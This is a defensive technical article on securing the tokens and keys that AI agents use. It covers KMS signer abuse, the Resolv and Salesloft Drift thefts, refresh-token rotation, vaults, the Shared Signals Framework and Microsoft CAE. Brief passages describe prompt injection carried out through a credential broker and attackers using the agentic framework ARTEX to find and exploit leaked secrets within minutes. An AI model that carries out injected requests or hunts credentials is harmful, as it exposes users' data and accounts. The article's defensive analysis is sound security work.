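An intruder who takes over Acme's authorization server can't copy the key from KMS but can call Sign as the server does. KMS checks that the caller has permission and that the algorithm suits the key, but it doesn't check the token's contents. It receives only a hash, so it can't distinguish a five-minute token for Lena's calendar from a one-year token for every calendar in the company. Switching to RAW messages wouldn't help, because KMS doesn't interpret those either.

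Once Acme discovers the intrusion, it can withdraw the server's permission to sign. That stops new signatures after a short delay but doesn't cancel the tokens the intruder already has, which can last as long as the intruder chose.

Suppose the calendar API rejects any token valid for more than five minutes. The intruder can still sign a year's worth of consecutive five-minute tokens in advance by giving them future start times. Each token would meet the five-minute limit and appear newly issued when its start time arrived. Signing all 105,120 tokens would take less than two minutes at the default limit of 1,000 signatures a second, and Acme would pay $1.58.

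After an intrusion like this, Acme has to withdraw the public key as well, just as if someone had stolen the private key. The hardware still helps, because the intruder can make new tokens only while they have access to KMS, and Acme can use the CloudTrail log to count the signatures the intruder requested.

### The Resolv theft

On 22 March 2026, thieves used a signing key in this way to create 80 million USR, a stablecoin meant to stay at one dollar. Resolv, the company behind USR, controlled the creation of new coins with a key in its cloud environment. The security company CertiK says this key was in KMS. It signed cryptocurrency transactions rather than API tokens, but the program that checked its signatures did much the same job as a token verifier.

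Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv’s $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack* summarises Resolv's post-mortem. The thieves got into some of Resolv's code repositories with a contractor's GitHub credential that had leaked from an unrelated project. There they installed an automated job that stole cloud credentials. Resolv's access controls blocked their first attempts to use the signing key, but the thieves then found a more powerful role that could change the key's access policy and used it to give themselves permission to sign.

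At 02:21 UTC the attackers created 50 million USR. According to Rekt's anonymous article *Resolv Labs*, they had deposited only $100,000 for it. They created another 30 million at 03:41 and exchanged much of the total for about $25 million in another cryptocurrency. The checking program accepted both requests because the signatures were valid. CertiK notes that the program enforced a minimum number of coins for each deposit but no maximum.

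Resolv said its monitoring detected the first transaction in real time, but the company didn't revoke the stolen credentials until 05:30, more than three hours later. OAK Research attributes part of the delay to an emergency stop that needed four people's signatures, while creating coins needed only one key. Requiring several signatures suits rare operations such as restoring a backup, but an emergency stop should be easier to use than the function it stops, since a false alarm does far less harm than a late response.

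None of these reports suggests that anyone copied the key, and keeping it in KMS did not prevent the theft. The weak point was the role that could rewrite the key's policy. On AWS, an administrator can also let another program use a key by creating a grant, a separate permission that leaves the policy unchanged. Acme therefore has to control who may change policies or create grants as strictly as who may sign. It can put the key in a separate AWS account whose administrators do not run its applications, and raise an alarm whenever anyone changes the policy or adds a grant.

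### A signer that checks what it signs

Resolv plans to cap how many coins anyone can create and to compare each request with market prices. A token issuer can apply similar limits before it signs. Acme can give a small separate program, the signer, permission to call Sign, and withhold that permission from its authorization server. The authorization server requests a specific token, and the signer either creates it or refuses.

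For the scheduling agent, the rules could be:

| Field | What the signer allows |
|---|---|
| Subject | Employees who have turned on the scheduling agent |
| Audience | The calendar API only |
| Scope | calendar.read |
| Lifetime | At most five minutes, starting now by the signer's own clock |
| Rate | At most 500 tokens a minute in total |

The rate is somewhat higher than normal use requires. If all 2,000 Acme employees used the agent continuously, they would need 400 five-minute tokens a minute.

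The signer has to build the token itself from these fields. If it accepted a hash, it couldn't check the claims that were hashed. If it accepted finished claims, an intruder might include the same field twice, so that the signer read one value and the calendar API read the other.

An intruder who takes over the authorization server can now get only five-minute tokens to read employees' calendars, at most 500 of them a minute. Without the signer, they could get 60,000 a minute for any purpose. They also can't get tokens that become valid later, because the signer sets the start time. When Acme cuts off their access, the last token expires within five minutes, and Acme doesn't have to replace the key unless the intruder reached the signer too.

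The intruder could still read many calendars in that time. The signer can limit this by requiring evidence that the authorization server can't produce alone, such as the identity provider's signed statement that Lena has logged in. The intruder could then get tokens only for employees whose statements they had captured.

The signer adds a service that has to stay up, and someone has to update its rules whenever Acme adds an API. If the rules are so loose that they never need changing, the signer offers little protection. The signer should run on separate machines. It should contain very little code and process no text from users or agents beyond the few fields it checks, because every extra feature gives an intruder another way in.

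A signer alone would not have prevented the Resolv theft, because the thieves could change the key's policy and so could have given themselves permission to call KMS directly. A limit in the program that checked the signatures would still have stopped them. For tokens, the equivalent is the calendar API's own record of what each agent may do.

### When the algorithm itself weakens

Keeping a key in KMS doesn't protect it if an attacker can calculate it from the public key. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to also withstand quantum computers.

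Three days earlier, the US government's main cybersecurity bodies (ONCD, CISA, and the National Security Agency, or NSA) had said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum algorithms faster.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) tries to work out which algorithms are affected. The advisory tells operators to look for the family that includes Ed25519 and for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. It accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA for the keys at the top of a certificate system, and 2,048-bit RSA where older equipment requires it. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, which would affect issuers that sign with ES256 or Ed25519.

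Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the new advisory would contain the same choices whether or not there was a new attack. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a statement from NIST, which sets the civilian standards, names no algorithms either.

Hurst's objection is fair, and the advisory alone can't settle the matter. But Acme doesn't need to know who is right, because avoiding 256-bit curves for new keys has little downside. P-384 signatures cost the same in KMS and are 32 bytes longer. Acme can also move from a 2,048-bit RSA key to a 3,072-bit one. KMS charges more for the longer key, but RS256 covers both, so Acme wouldn't have to ask other companies to change their software.

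Valsorda regards both as stopgaps until issuers can use ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard. AWS (2025) added ML-DSA to KMS in June 2025, with the same CreateKey and Sign functions as before. The signatures are much larger. SignMyCode lists these sizes, to which the last column adds the length in a JWT:

| Key type | Public key | Signature | Signature as text in a JWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML_DSA_44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 3,227 characters |
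| ML_DSA_65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 4,412 characters |
| ML_DSA_87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 6,170 characters |

A P-384 signature takes 128 characters. Agents send their token in a header with every request, and some web servers by default refuse header lines longer than about 8,000 characters. The largest type of signature leaves fewer than 2,000 characters for the rest of the line.

Getting verifiers to support the new algorithm is the slow part of the move. Acme can update its own services in weeks but has to wait for other companies to update theirs. Since each token is for one service, Acme can sign with ML-DSA for services that are ready and with P-384 for the rest. It should give the two groups separate key sets, because an attacker who broke the weaker key could forge tokens for any verifier that accepts both. Hurst warns of the same problem with certificates, where a program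 that trusts a new root is still exposed for as long as it also trusts a breakable old one.

An attacker can record an encrypted message today and read it years later, but a forged token is useful only while some verifier still trusts the key. If calculating a private key took three months, an issuer that changed its key every month would be safe from that attack. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows how long the new attacks take, and Valsorda expects attacks to improve.

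Organisations disagree about how quickly to move. Hurst reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still points to its 2025 timetable, which says the most important work should be finished by January 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

A key-bound token also depends on the agent's own key, which may take longer to change than Acme's because many of the security chips in today's laptops can't create ML-DSA keys. Hurst advises buyers to ask hardware makers how they would change a device's algorithm, because it may require replacing the circuit board. Until those laptops are replaced, Acme can use a longer RSA key or P-384 if the chip supports it, or keep an ML-DSA key in software, where malware could copy it.

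## The Salesloft Drift theft: cancelling an AI chat agent's tokens

A thief who can't forge tokens can still steal genuine ones. In August 2025, intruders stole OAuth tokens held by Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, owns Drift. The tokens connected Drift to many customers' Salesforce accounts, where they kept their sales records and support cases.

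*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's threat intelligence group (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the intruders used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. One was the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes its loss as mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic data from support cases.

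Larsen and colleagues believe the intruders mainly wanted credentials. The intruders exported records in bulk, then searched them for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data company Snowflake. Support cases are a good place to look because people paste keys into them when asking for help. The intruders also deleted their query jobs, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs, so victims could still find out what was stolen.

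According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. When Salesloft published this account in September, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the intruders got into either the GitHub account or the AWS environment, or why it kept the tokens there.

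### Twelve days to the first mass revocation

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | First known misuse of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 9 August | The intruders read some Google Workspace mail with tokens from Drift Email, a related product |
| 18 August | Last known misuse of the Salesforce tokens |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
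| 27 August | Salesforce announces that it has disabled its connection to Drift |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the Drift Email tokens; Salesforce announces that it has disabled every Salesloft integration |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

The mass revocation came 12 days after the first misuse and two days after the last data export for which Google gives a date. It prevented further use of the tokens, but the data had already been stolen. Victims took time to find out. According to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a list of victims' statements, the software company Workday learned of the compromise on 23 August.

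Salesloft first believed that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August, Google discovered that the intruders had also used email tokens 19 days earlier. Google then revoked those tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. If Salesloft had assumed this on 20 August, it could have cut off the other connections eight days sooner.

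Salesloft also asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce as soon as it had revoked the old tokens. Customers who did so gave Drift new tokens before outside investigators had examined its systems. Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that Salesloft hired, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. None of the accounts reports that the intruders stole a second set of tokens, but customers could not rule this out when they reconnected. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record the two later shutdowns, which ended this risk for Salesforce data.

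OAuth made the clean-up easier. Salesloft replaced the client keys Drift used to identify itself to other services, and says this invalidated all the affected tokens at once. It could not do the same for API keys, so customers who had used them to connect Drift to other services had to log in to each service and delete the key there.

### Why expiry did not contain the theft

Drift had refresh tokens as well as access tokens because a chat agent has to work when nobody is there to sign in. A thief with a stolen refresh token can get new access tokens as the agent does, although a server may also require the client's credential.

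None of the accounts gives the lifetime of Drift's access tokens. If each token lasted an hour, the intruders could have kept their access for the ten days by renewing about 240 times. The accounts also don't say whether the intruders had Drift's client keys. Mandiant found that the intruders took secrets from environment variables, and Salesloft says replacing the client keys prevented re-entry, so it would have been unwise to assume those keys were safe.

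### One refresh token, two holders

With refresh-token rotation, the authorization server issues a new refresh token at every renewal and accepts each one only once. If someone presents a used token, the server treats it as held by two parties and cancels every refresh token descended from the same sign-in. This is called reuse detection.

Suppose Lena's scheduling agent gets ten-minute access tokens from a server that works this way:

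| Time | Event | Server's response |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent receives access token A1 and refresh token R1 | Records R1 as unused |
| 09:04 | A thief copies R1 | Sees nothing |
| 09:06 | The thief presents R1 | Issues A2 and R2, and marks R1 as used |
| 09:10 | A1 expires and the agent presents R1 | Recognises a used token, cancels R2 and refuses the agent |
| 09:16 | A2 expires and the thief presents R2 | Refuses |

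The thief gets ten minutes of access. By renewing again just before 09:10, they could stretch this almost to 09:20, because APIs that check tokens offline would accept the last access token until it expired:

latest access = owner's next renewal + access-token lifetime

If the agent renews first, the thief gets no new token. The agent presents R1 at 09:10 and receives R2. When the thief presents R1 at 09:12, the server cancels R2. In both cases Lena has to sign in again, because the server can't distinguish the agent from the thief and has to cut off both.

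RFC 9700, the IETF's security guidance for OAuth, requires servers to rotate refresh tokens or bind them to a key when the client can't keep its own credential secret, as with an app on a laptop. The rule did not apply to Drift, which ran on Salesloft's servers and could keep a credential secret.

### When reuse detection fails

The server detects the theft only when the owner's agent presents the old token. If Lena's agent runs only on Mondays and the thief takes its token on Monday afternoon, the thief can keep renewing it for a week. If she has stopped using the agent but never disconnected it, the thief can continue until the server's own limit. A thief who controls the agent's machine can get the same result by stopping the agent.

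An intruder who can keep reading the token store can use an easier method, copying each new access token and never renewing anything, so the server receives only normal requests from a single holder. At Drift, rotation would have helped most if the intruders had copied the tokens once and left, and much less if they still had access to the token store. In the first case, the agent's next renewals would have failed for hundreds of customers, probably within hours, giving Salesloft an alarm that was hard to miss.

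Reuse detection also raises false alarms. If the network drops the server's reply at 09:10, the agent never receives R2 and tries R1 again, which the server mistakes for theft. Two copies of an agent that share a refresh token cause the same problem when both renew at once. Some servers therefore accept a used token for a short grace period, such as 30 seconds. This keeps the agents running, but the server won't detect a thief who presents the token within that period.

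A refresh token that the server has bound to a hardware-protected key has none of these gaps, as long as the thief can't also use the key.

### Vaults and brokers

Neither rotation nor expiry keeps a token away from the language model. A token vault stores refresh tokens and API keys outside the agent. Some vaults hand the agent a short-lived access token when it needs one. A broker goes further and makes the call itself:

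1. Lena connects her calendar once in the browser. The vault receives the refresh token and stores it under her name.
2. The agent asks the broker to list Lena's events, and proves its own identity with its workload identity.
3. The broker checks that this agent may read this calendar for Lena.
4. The broker gets an access token from the vault, which renews it if necessary, and adds it to the request.
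5. The calendar API replies, and the broker passes the events to the agent without the token.

Lena's token never reaches the model, its logs or any package the agent installs. The vault can renew each token in one place, which avoids the false alarms caused by agents renewing at the same time. An administrator can cut the agent off by changing one rule in the broker, even for services that offer only API keys.

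The agent can still make the wrong request. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt injection to social engineering. A broker that allows any calendar request will also carry out an injected one. Because the broker protects only the credential, the rules in step 3 have to protect the calendar.

### Seven hundred customers in one place

The main drawback of Drift's token store was that it kept customers' tokens together in one company's cloud environment. Although each customer had given permission separately, a single intrusion exposed hundreds of tokens.

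Suppose 700 companies store their own tokens, and each has a 2% chance of having them stolen in a given year. On average, 14 companies a year have a theft. If all 700 use a shared vault with a 1% chance of theft, the average falls to seven, but a theft hits all 700 companies on the same day. Attackers will also put more effort into breaking into the shared vault than into any one company, so the 1% is harder to achieve than it looks.

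Attackers already look for such stores. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, by Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath (2026), examines attacks on exposed AI systems. These include LiteLLM, a gateway that holds an organisation's keys for AI model providers because it passes requests to them. According to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Exploit AI Infrastructure to Steal API Keys*, the attackers also targeted RAGFlow, a retrieval tool, and Kestra, which runs workflows. They used what they found to steal credentials, keep their access and mine cryptocurrency.

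Encrypting the stored tokens helps little if the vault's software can decrypt all of them, as with the Kubernetes Secrets at Hugging Face. Like Acme's signer, a vault could require proof that Lena has signed in before releasing her token, but this doesn't suit an agent that works overnight, such as Drift.

Restricting a token to certain IP addresses is simpler. Salesloft publishes the addresses Drift uses to connect to other services, and told customers to suspect any successful Drift login from another address. The addresses Salesloft listed as malicious included many exit nodes of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If a customer's Salesforce account had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's published addresses, it would have refused those connections. The intruders would have had to send their queries through Drift's own systems, where Salesloft had a better chance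 of noticing them.

For a company with few security staff, a well-run vault is probably still safer than API keys in settings files, because so many of those keys leak. The company should be able to cancel its tokens both in the vault and at the API, since an intruder who has copied a token can use it without the vault.

### An AI tool's way into Vercel

In April 2026 a similar attack reached Vercel, which hosts websites and other programs for developers. Trend Micro traces it to Context.ai, whose AI tool had OAuth access to Google Workspace. Malware that steals passwords and other secrets infected Context.ai around February. The attackers then used Context.ai's OAuth tokens to get into Vercel's internal systems, where they could read environment variables from a limited number of customer projects.

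Vercel published a security bulletin on 19 April, roughly two months after the infection. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed the attack chain and named Context.ai. Vercel later found a few more compromised accounts and signs of an unrelated intrusion, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*.

Changing a password doesn't necessarily cancel an OAuth grant, the permission a user gives an outside application, so a company has to review its grants separately. Cancelling a grant isn't enough if an intruder has already used it, because the intruder may have copied other credentials. Environment variables often contain database passwords and API keys, each of which works until its own issuer cancels it. Drift's customers had the same problem with the AWS keys in their support cases. Revoking Drift's tokens on 20 August didn't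 cancel those keys, and Larsen and colleagues told victims to search their Salesforce records for secrets and replace any they found.

### From search to theft in five minutes

The Drift intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account in March but did not start stealing customers' data until August. Other attackers now use AI agents to do comparable work in minutes.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers who use ARTEX, an open-source hacking framework, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application uses such a secret to sign in as itself, so no user has to approve the sign-in. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that from 28 October attackers at a single internet address signed in to other organisations' environments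 with secrets that still worked. In one case the attackers took data from Azure Storage and from Azure Key Vault, where companies keep keys and passwords.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a sponsored article by GitGuardian, reports that the agent began taking data from Key Vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the API, and about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one. The five minutes don't include the time the secret had already been public, which may have been long.

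Attackers don't need a secret scanner to find credentials. GitGuardian counted roughly 45 agentic attack frameworks, including variants, and only four came with a scanner connected to the agent. It tested a version of ARTEX without a scanner on a simulated repository containing nine planted credentials, and concluded that the ability to run commands and read web pages is enough.

The FBI published an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. According to Reed's (2026) summary of the alert in *SecBlog Weekly 012*, various attackers had used the framework since at least August, and some gained privileged access less than three hours after first choosing a target. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

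### Decoy credentials, used within ten seconds

hrbrmstr's decoy experiment measures the interval more directly because it records when each credential was created. The honeypots offered files named ".env", where developers often keep secrets. Each copy contained temporary AWS credentials for a role whose policy denied every action, and any attempt to use them raised an alert.

On 29 August 2026 a machine in Tokyo stole 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds after AWS had issued them, the same machine made 19 calls to the cheapest of Amazon's Nova AI models, and AWS refused them all. A machine in Brussels showed the same ten-second gap on 3 September. The ten-second figure comes from only these two runs, and hrbrmstr can't tell whether one person was behind all the machines. Another operator used separate machines to steal credentials and try them out, and made 34 calls in one second.

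The figures show what thieves can do with an automated script, but not how long a typical secret survives, because these servers were designed to be robbed. The script also looked for the settings files of AI tools such as Claude Desktop and Cursor.

### What these speeds mean for scheduled rotation

Many companies replace their keys on a fixed schedule. If thefts happen at random times and each replacement cancels the old key, the chance that the replacement comes before the thief's first use is:

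chance = time the thief needs ÷ time between replacements

| Key replaced every | Average access left after a theft | Beats a thief who needs 10 seconds | Beats a thief who needs 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | Once in 777,600 thefts | Once in 25,920 thefts |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | Once in 8,640 thefts | Once in 288 thefts |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | Once in 360 thefts | Once in 12 thefts |

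No practical replacement schedule prevents a thief from using a stolen key once, but a schedule limits how long the thief can keep using it and disables forgotten keys that leaked years ago. In August 2026, Truffle Security found leaked AWS keys that still worked, including 768 that gave full control of a company's account. Replacing keys even once a year would have disabled most of them, since the median working key was five years old.

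Rotation schedules often leave out the keys that produce short-lived tokens. A GitHub App, a program that developers connect to their repositories, signs a JWT with its private key and exchanges it for an access token that lasts an hour. The private key itself has no expiry date, so a company that counted only its hour-long tokens would overestimate its protection. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked GitHub App keys that still worked, some with administrator access.

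Replacing a key also fails if the new key is stored where the old one leaked. If a web server exposes its ".env" file and a nightly job writes a new key into that file, a thief who returns each morning will always have a working key. The company has to close the leak before it replaces the key, just as Salesloft should have secured Drift before asking customers to reconnect.

To stop a thief who acts within ten seconds, a company has to restrict in advance what the key can do, or have software cancel it at the first sign of misuse. Decoy keys can provide that sign. In hrbrmstr's experiment, the alert came while the thief was still at work, and each decoy needed only a role with no permissions. A thief who finds only real keys won't trigger an alert, so it makes sense to put decoys in the same files and folders as the real keys.

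## The Shared Signals Framework: cancelling access when an anomaly appears

A decoy key can raise an alert within seconds, but the company that gets the alert often doesn't run the service the thief is using. If someone uses a decoy planted on the machine that runs Lena's scheduling agent, Acme learns of the theft, but the calendar vendor keeps accepting the agent's stolen token. People pass on such news slowly or not at all. In Drift's case, 12 days went by before the first mass revocation of its tokens, and Hugging Face's alert paged nobody.

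The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) is a standard for automatically sending notices of security events from one service to another. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025, along with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the messages about sessions that have ended or changed. Apple, IBM and Okta were among the early adopters. OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports the first tests between products that use the final versions, in October 2025. The CAEP Interoperability Profile, which is meant to make such products work together reliably, is unfinished. According to OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review.

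### From an alert to a refused request

Suppose the decoy alert comes at 14:00:00 and Acme's identity provider immediately ends the scheduling agent's sessions for Lena. It then sends the calendar vendor a signed JWT called a security event token. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define the "session revoked" event used here:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
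|---|---|---|
| typ (header) | secevent+jwt | This is a security event, not an access token |
| iss | login.acme.example | The sender, Acme's identity provider |
| aud | calendar.example/events | The receiver, the calendar vendor |
| jti | 9d41…07be | A serial number for this event alone |
| iat | 14:00:01 | When the sender created the event |
| txn | decoy-3071 | A label that other events with the same cause can share |
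| sub_id, user | u-4471 | Lena, under her name at Acme |
| sub_id, application | scheduler.example | The scheduling agent |
| events | session-revoked | What happened |
| event_timestamp | 14:00:00 | When Acme revoked the sessions |
| initiating_entity | policy | An automatic rule made the decision |
| reason_admin | Decoy key used | An explanation for the vendor's administrators |

The event has no expiry field. Access tokens must have one, so a verifier that follows Bertocci's standard won't accept the event as an access token. A missing application field works as a wildcard, so if Acme named only Lena, the event would cover all her sessions with the vendor, including the one in her own browser.

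The vendor could handle the event like this:

1. At 14:00:02 it receives the event and checks the signature against the identity provider's published key set. It also checks that the issuer and audience are the ones it expects.
2. It looks up u-4471 and finds Lena's account, 90213.
3. It stores a rule to refuse this agent's tokens for Lena if their issue time is before 14:00:02.
4. At 14:00:10 the thief presents an access token issued at 13:58. The signature is valid and the token has almost three minutes left, but the API finds the rule and refuses the request.

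The vendor's authorization server has to apply the same rule to ID-JAGs, or the thief could exchange one issued at 13:59:30 for a new access token. The vendor can delete the rule after five minutes, because every token it covers will have expired by then. Lena's own copy of the agent also loses access until Acme has checked the machine and its identity provider issues a new ID-JAG.

Events can also travel the other way. The calendar vendor could report each session it starts or sees in use, and Acme's identity provider could compare these reports with its own records. A session that the provider never authorised would point to a forged token, which Acme could otherwise find only by comparing logs.

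### When an event has no effect

The sender can't force the receiver to act. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) leaves it to each pair of companies to decide whether an event is only informational or requires the receiver to cut off access. Acme should therefore put the required response and a time limit in its contract with the vendor.

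The connection can also fail without anyone noticing. The receiver sets it up by creating a stream, for which it chooses the event types it wants and whether the sender should push events to it or hold them for collection. Three settings need attention:

- Some senders start a stream with no subjects. The vendor then gets no events about Lena until it adds her.
- A sender may pause or delete a stream after a period without activity from the receiver. It has to announce a pause, but the vendor needs to have someone or something watching for the announcement.
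- A sender can mark a field such as "application" as critical. A receiver that can't process a critical field has to discard the whole event, including the revocation.

The framework lets the receiver request a test event at any time. A vendor that requests one every few minutes will discover a broken stream before it needs the stream in an emergency.

### Four ways to make a cancellation take effect

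Pushed events are one of four ways an API can detect that a token is no longer valid. The simplest is to wait for the token to expire.

Introspection, defined in RFC 7662, means asking the issuer. The API sends it the token and gets back a short answer, which for a cancelled token is just:

```
{ "active": false }
```

A related standard, RFC 7009, lets a client ask the issuer to revoke a token. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the German security company ERNW, points out that this informs only the issuer, so it has no effect on an API that checks JWTs offline. Microsoft's Entra ID supports neither RFC 7009 nor token introspection. Microsoft says it left out introspection because a request to the issuer for every API call would add too much overhead.

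With a status list, the issuer gives each token a position in a string of bits. A 0 means the token is valid and a 1 means the issuer has cancelled it. The issuer signs and publishes the whole string, and the API downloads it regularly. A million tokens need a million bits, or 125 kilobytes before compression. With two bits per token, the issuer can also mark a token as suspended and later restore it.

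The costs differ greatly for an API that receives 1,000 calls a second from agents with a million valid five-minute tokens between them:

| Method | Longest delay after the issuer cancels a token | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Five minutes, plus any clock leeway | None |
| Introspection | None, unless the API reuses recent answers | 86.4 million requests a day, and calls fail if the issuer is down |
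| Status list, downloaded every minute | About a minute | 1,440 downloads a day, at most 180 megabytes in total |
| Pushed event | Usually seconds or minutes, but five minutes if the event is lost | One message per cancellation, and a check against the stored rules on each call |

Introspection makes sense for rare and dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, where one more request hardly matters. For ordinary calls, short-lived tokens and pushed events work well together because the event cancels access quickly, and expiry limits the damage if the event never arrives.

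### Cancelling sessions at AWS

AWS has no function for cancelling a single set of temporary credentials, such as those a data catalogue gives a query engine. Instead, an administrator adds a policy to the role that denies everything to sessions older than a chosen time:

```
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": { "DateLessThan":
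        { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-05T14:00:00Z" } } } ] }
```

AWS checks the policy on every request, so the credentials stop working as soon as the change has spread through its systems. The "Revoke active sessions" button in the AWS console adds the same kind of policy.

The policy applies to every older session of the role. If Acme's catalogue uses one role for all its tables, cutting off one agent makes the other agents' queries fail until their engines get new credentials. Acme can avoid this by giving each agent's session its own name and denying only the name of the agent being cut off, or limit it by using separate roles.

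A thief who can still request credentials will get newer ones, so Acme has to block those requests first. It also has to find out which other roles the thief used. If the thief used a session under one role to start a session under another, the second session has its own issue time and depends on the second role's policies, so it continues until Acme adds the denial to that role too.

### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

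The largest deployment of pushed cancellation described here is Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE), which builds on CAEP and became generally available in January 2022. Microsoft describes the process for a user whose access an administrator revokes:

1. The user's program asks Entra ID for a token and indicates that it can handle a sudden refusal. Entra ID marks the token accordingly.
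2. The administrator revokes the user's sessions, and Entra ID sends an event to services such as Exchange Online.
3. The program presents its token. Exchange Online finds the event and refuses the request, with a message that the program needs a new token.
4. The program returns to Entra ID, which checks all its policies again and makes the user sign in.

Entra ID also sends events when an administrator disables or deletes an account, when a password changes, when someone turns on multifactor authentication for the user, and when Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk. ERNW timed these events at four services, polling every ten seconds until a request failed:

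| | Microsoft's documentation | ERNW's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of an ordinary access token | One hour by default | 60 to 90 minutes |
| Lifetime of a CAE token | Up to 28 hours | Extended at 7 of 33 services |
| Delay after a critical event | Up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds at SharePoint and Teams, often up to 5 minutes at Exchange |
| Delay after a move to a forbidden network | None | None |
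| Delay after a change to a policy or group | Up to a day | Not tested |

ERNW made only three measurements for each combination, so the figures give only a rough idea of the delays. The zero delay for network changes is the most dependable figure because it was the same every time. Cancelling access when the network changes also suits agents that always run at the same addresses, as Drift did.

The longer lifetime is harder to justify. Microsoft argues that a token can safely last 28 hours because events will cancel it if something goes wrong. That holds only for thefts that somebody detects. Suppose a thief steals a new token, and Acme's detected thefts end after 15 minutes. If q is the share of thefts that Acme detects, 28-hour tokens do as well on average as one-hour tokens when:

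0.25q + 28(1 − q) = 1, so q ≈ 0.97

Acme would have to detect 97% of thefts within 15 minutes to break even. It can avoid this trade-off by setting a sign-in frequency, and CAE events will continue to work. ERNW found that any sign-in frequency value returns CAE tokens to a lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes.

CAE's limited coverage is a bigger problem. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found support for CAE in 33, or about 4.5%. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, from which the ARTEX attackers took data, showed no sign of support. Other companies can't connect their own APIs to CAE, except indirectly through a Microsoft network product.

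The client also decides with each request whether to ask for a CAE token. ERNW saw Microsoft's own programs request ordinary tokens from services that support CAE. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) suggests that Microsoft wanted to accommodate older programs, and argues that its own clients should by now use CAE tokens whenever they can. A thief with a stolen refresh token can also request an ordinary access token, which the events do not affect. Companies therefore need key-bound refresh tokens before they can rely on CAE against this kind of theft.

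### What Entra does for agents

Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) scheduled the general release of access policies and risk detection for agents for July 2026. The risk detection works out what is normal for an agent and then looks for departures from it. Microsoft lists six reasons for flagging an agent:

- It tried to use resources it doesn't normally use.
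- It signed in much more often than usual.
- It tried and failed to reach something it has no permission for.
- It signed in on behalf of a user whom Entra ID already considers risky.
- Its activity matched a known pattern of attack.
- An administrator confirmed that someone had compromised it.

All six are "offline" detections, meaning Entra ID makes them after the sign-in, not during it. Someone who copies an agent's access token and sends it straight to an API doesn't sign in, so a rule about sign-ins may never trigger.

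Once Entra ID has flagged an agent, a policy can block it from getting new tokens. According to Microsoft, Entra ID applies these policies when it issues or refreshes a token, so a token the agent already has can keep working for about an hour unless the API supports CAE. Agents that use API keys bypass the policies. When an agent acts for a signed-in user, as Lena's does, the policy has to name the user, because a rule about risky agents doesn't apply to that kind of token.

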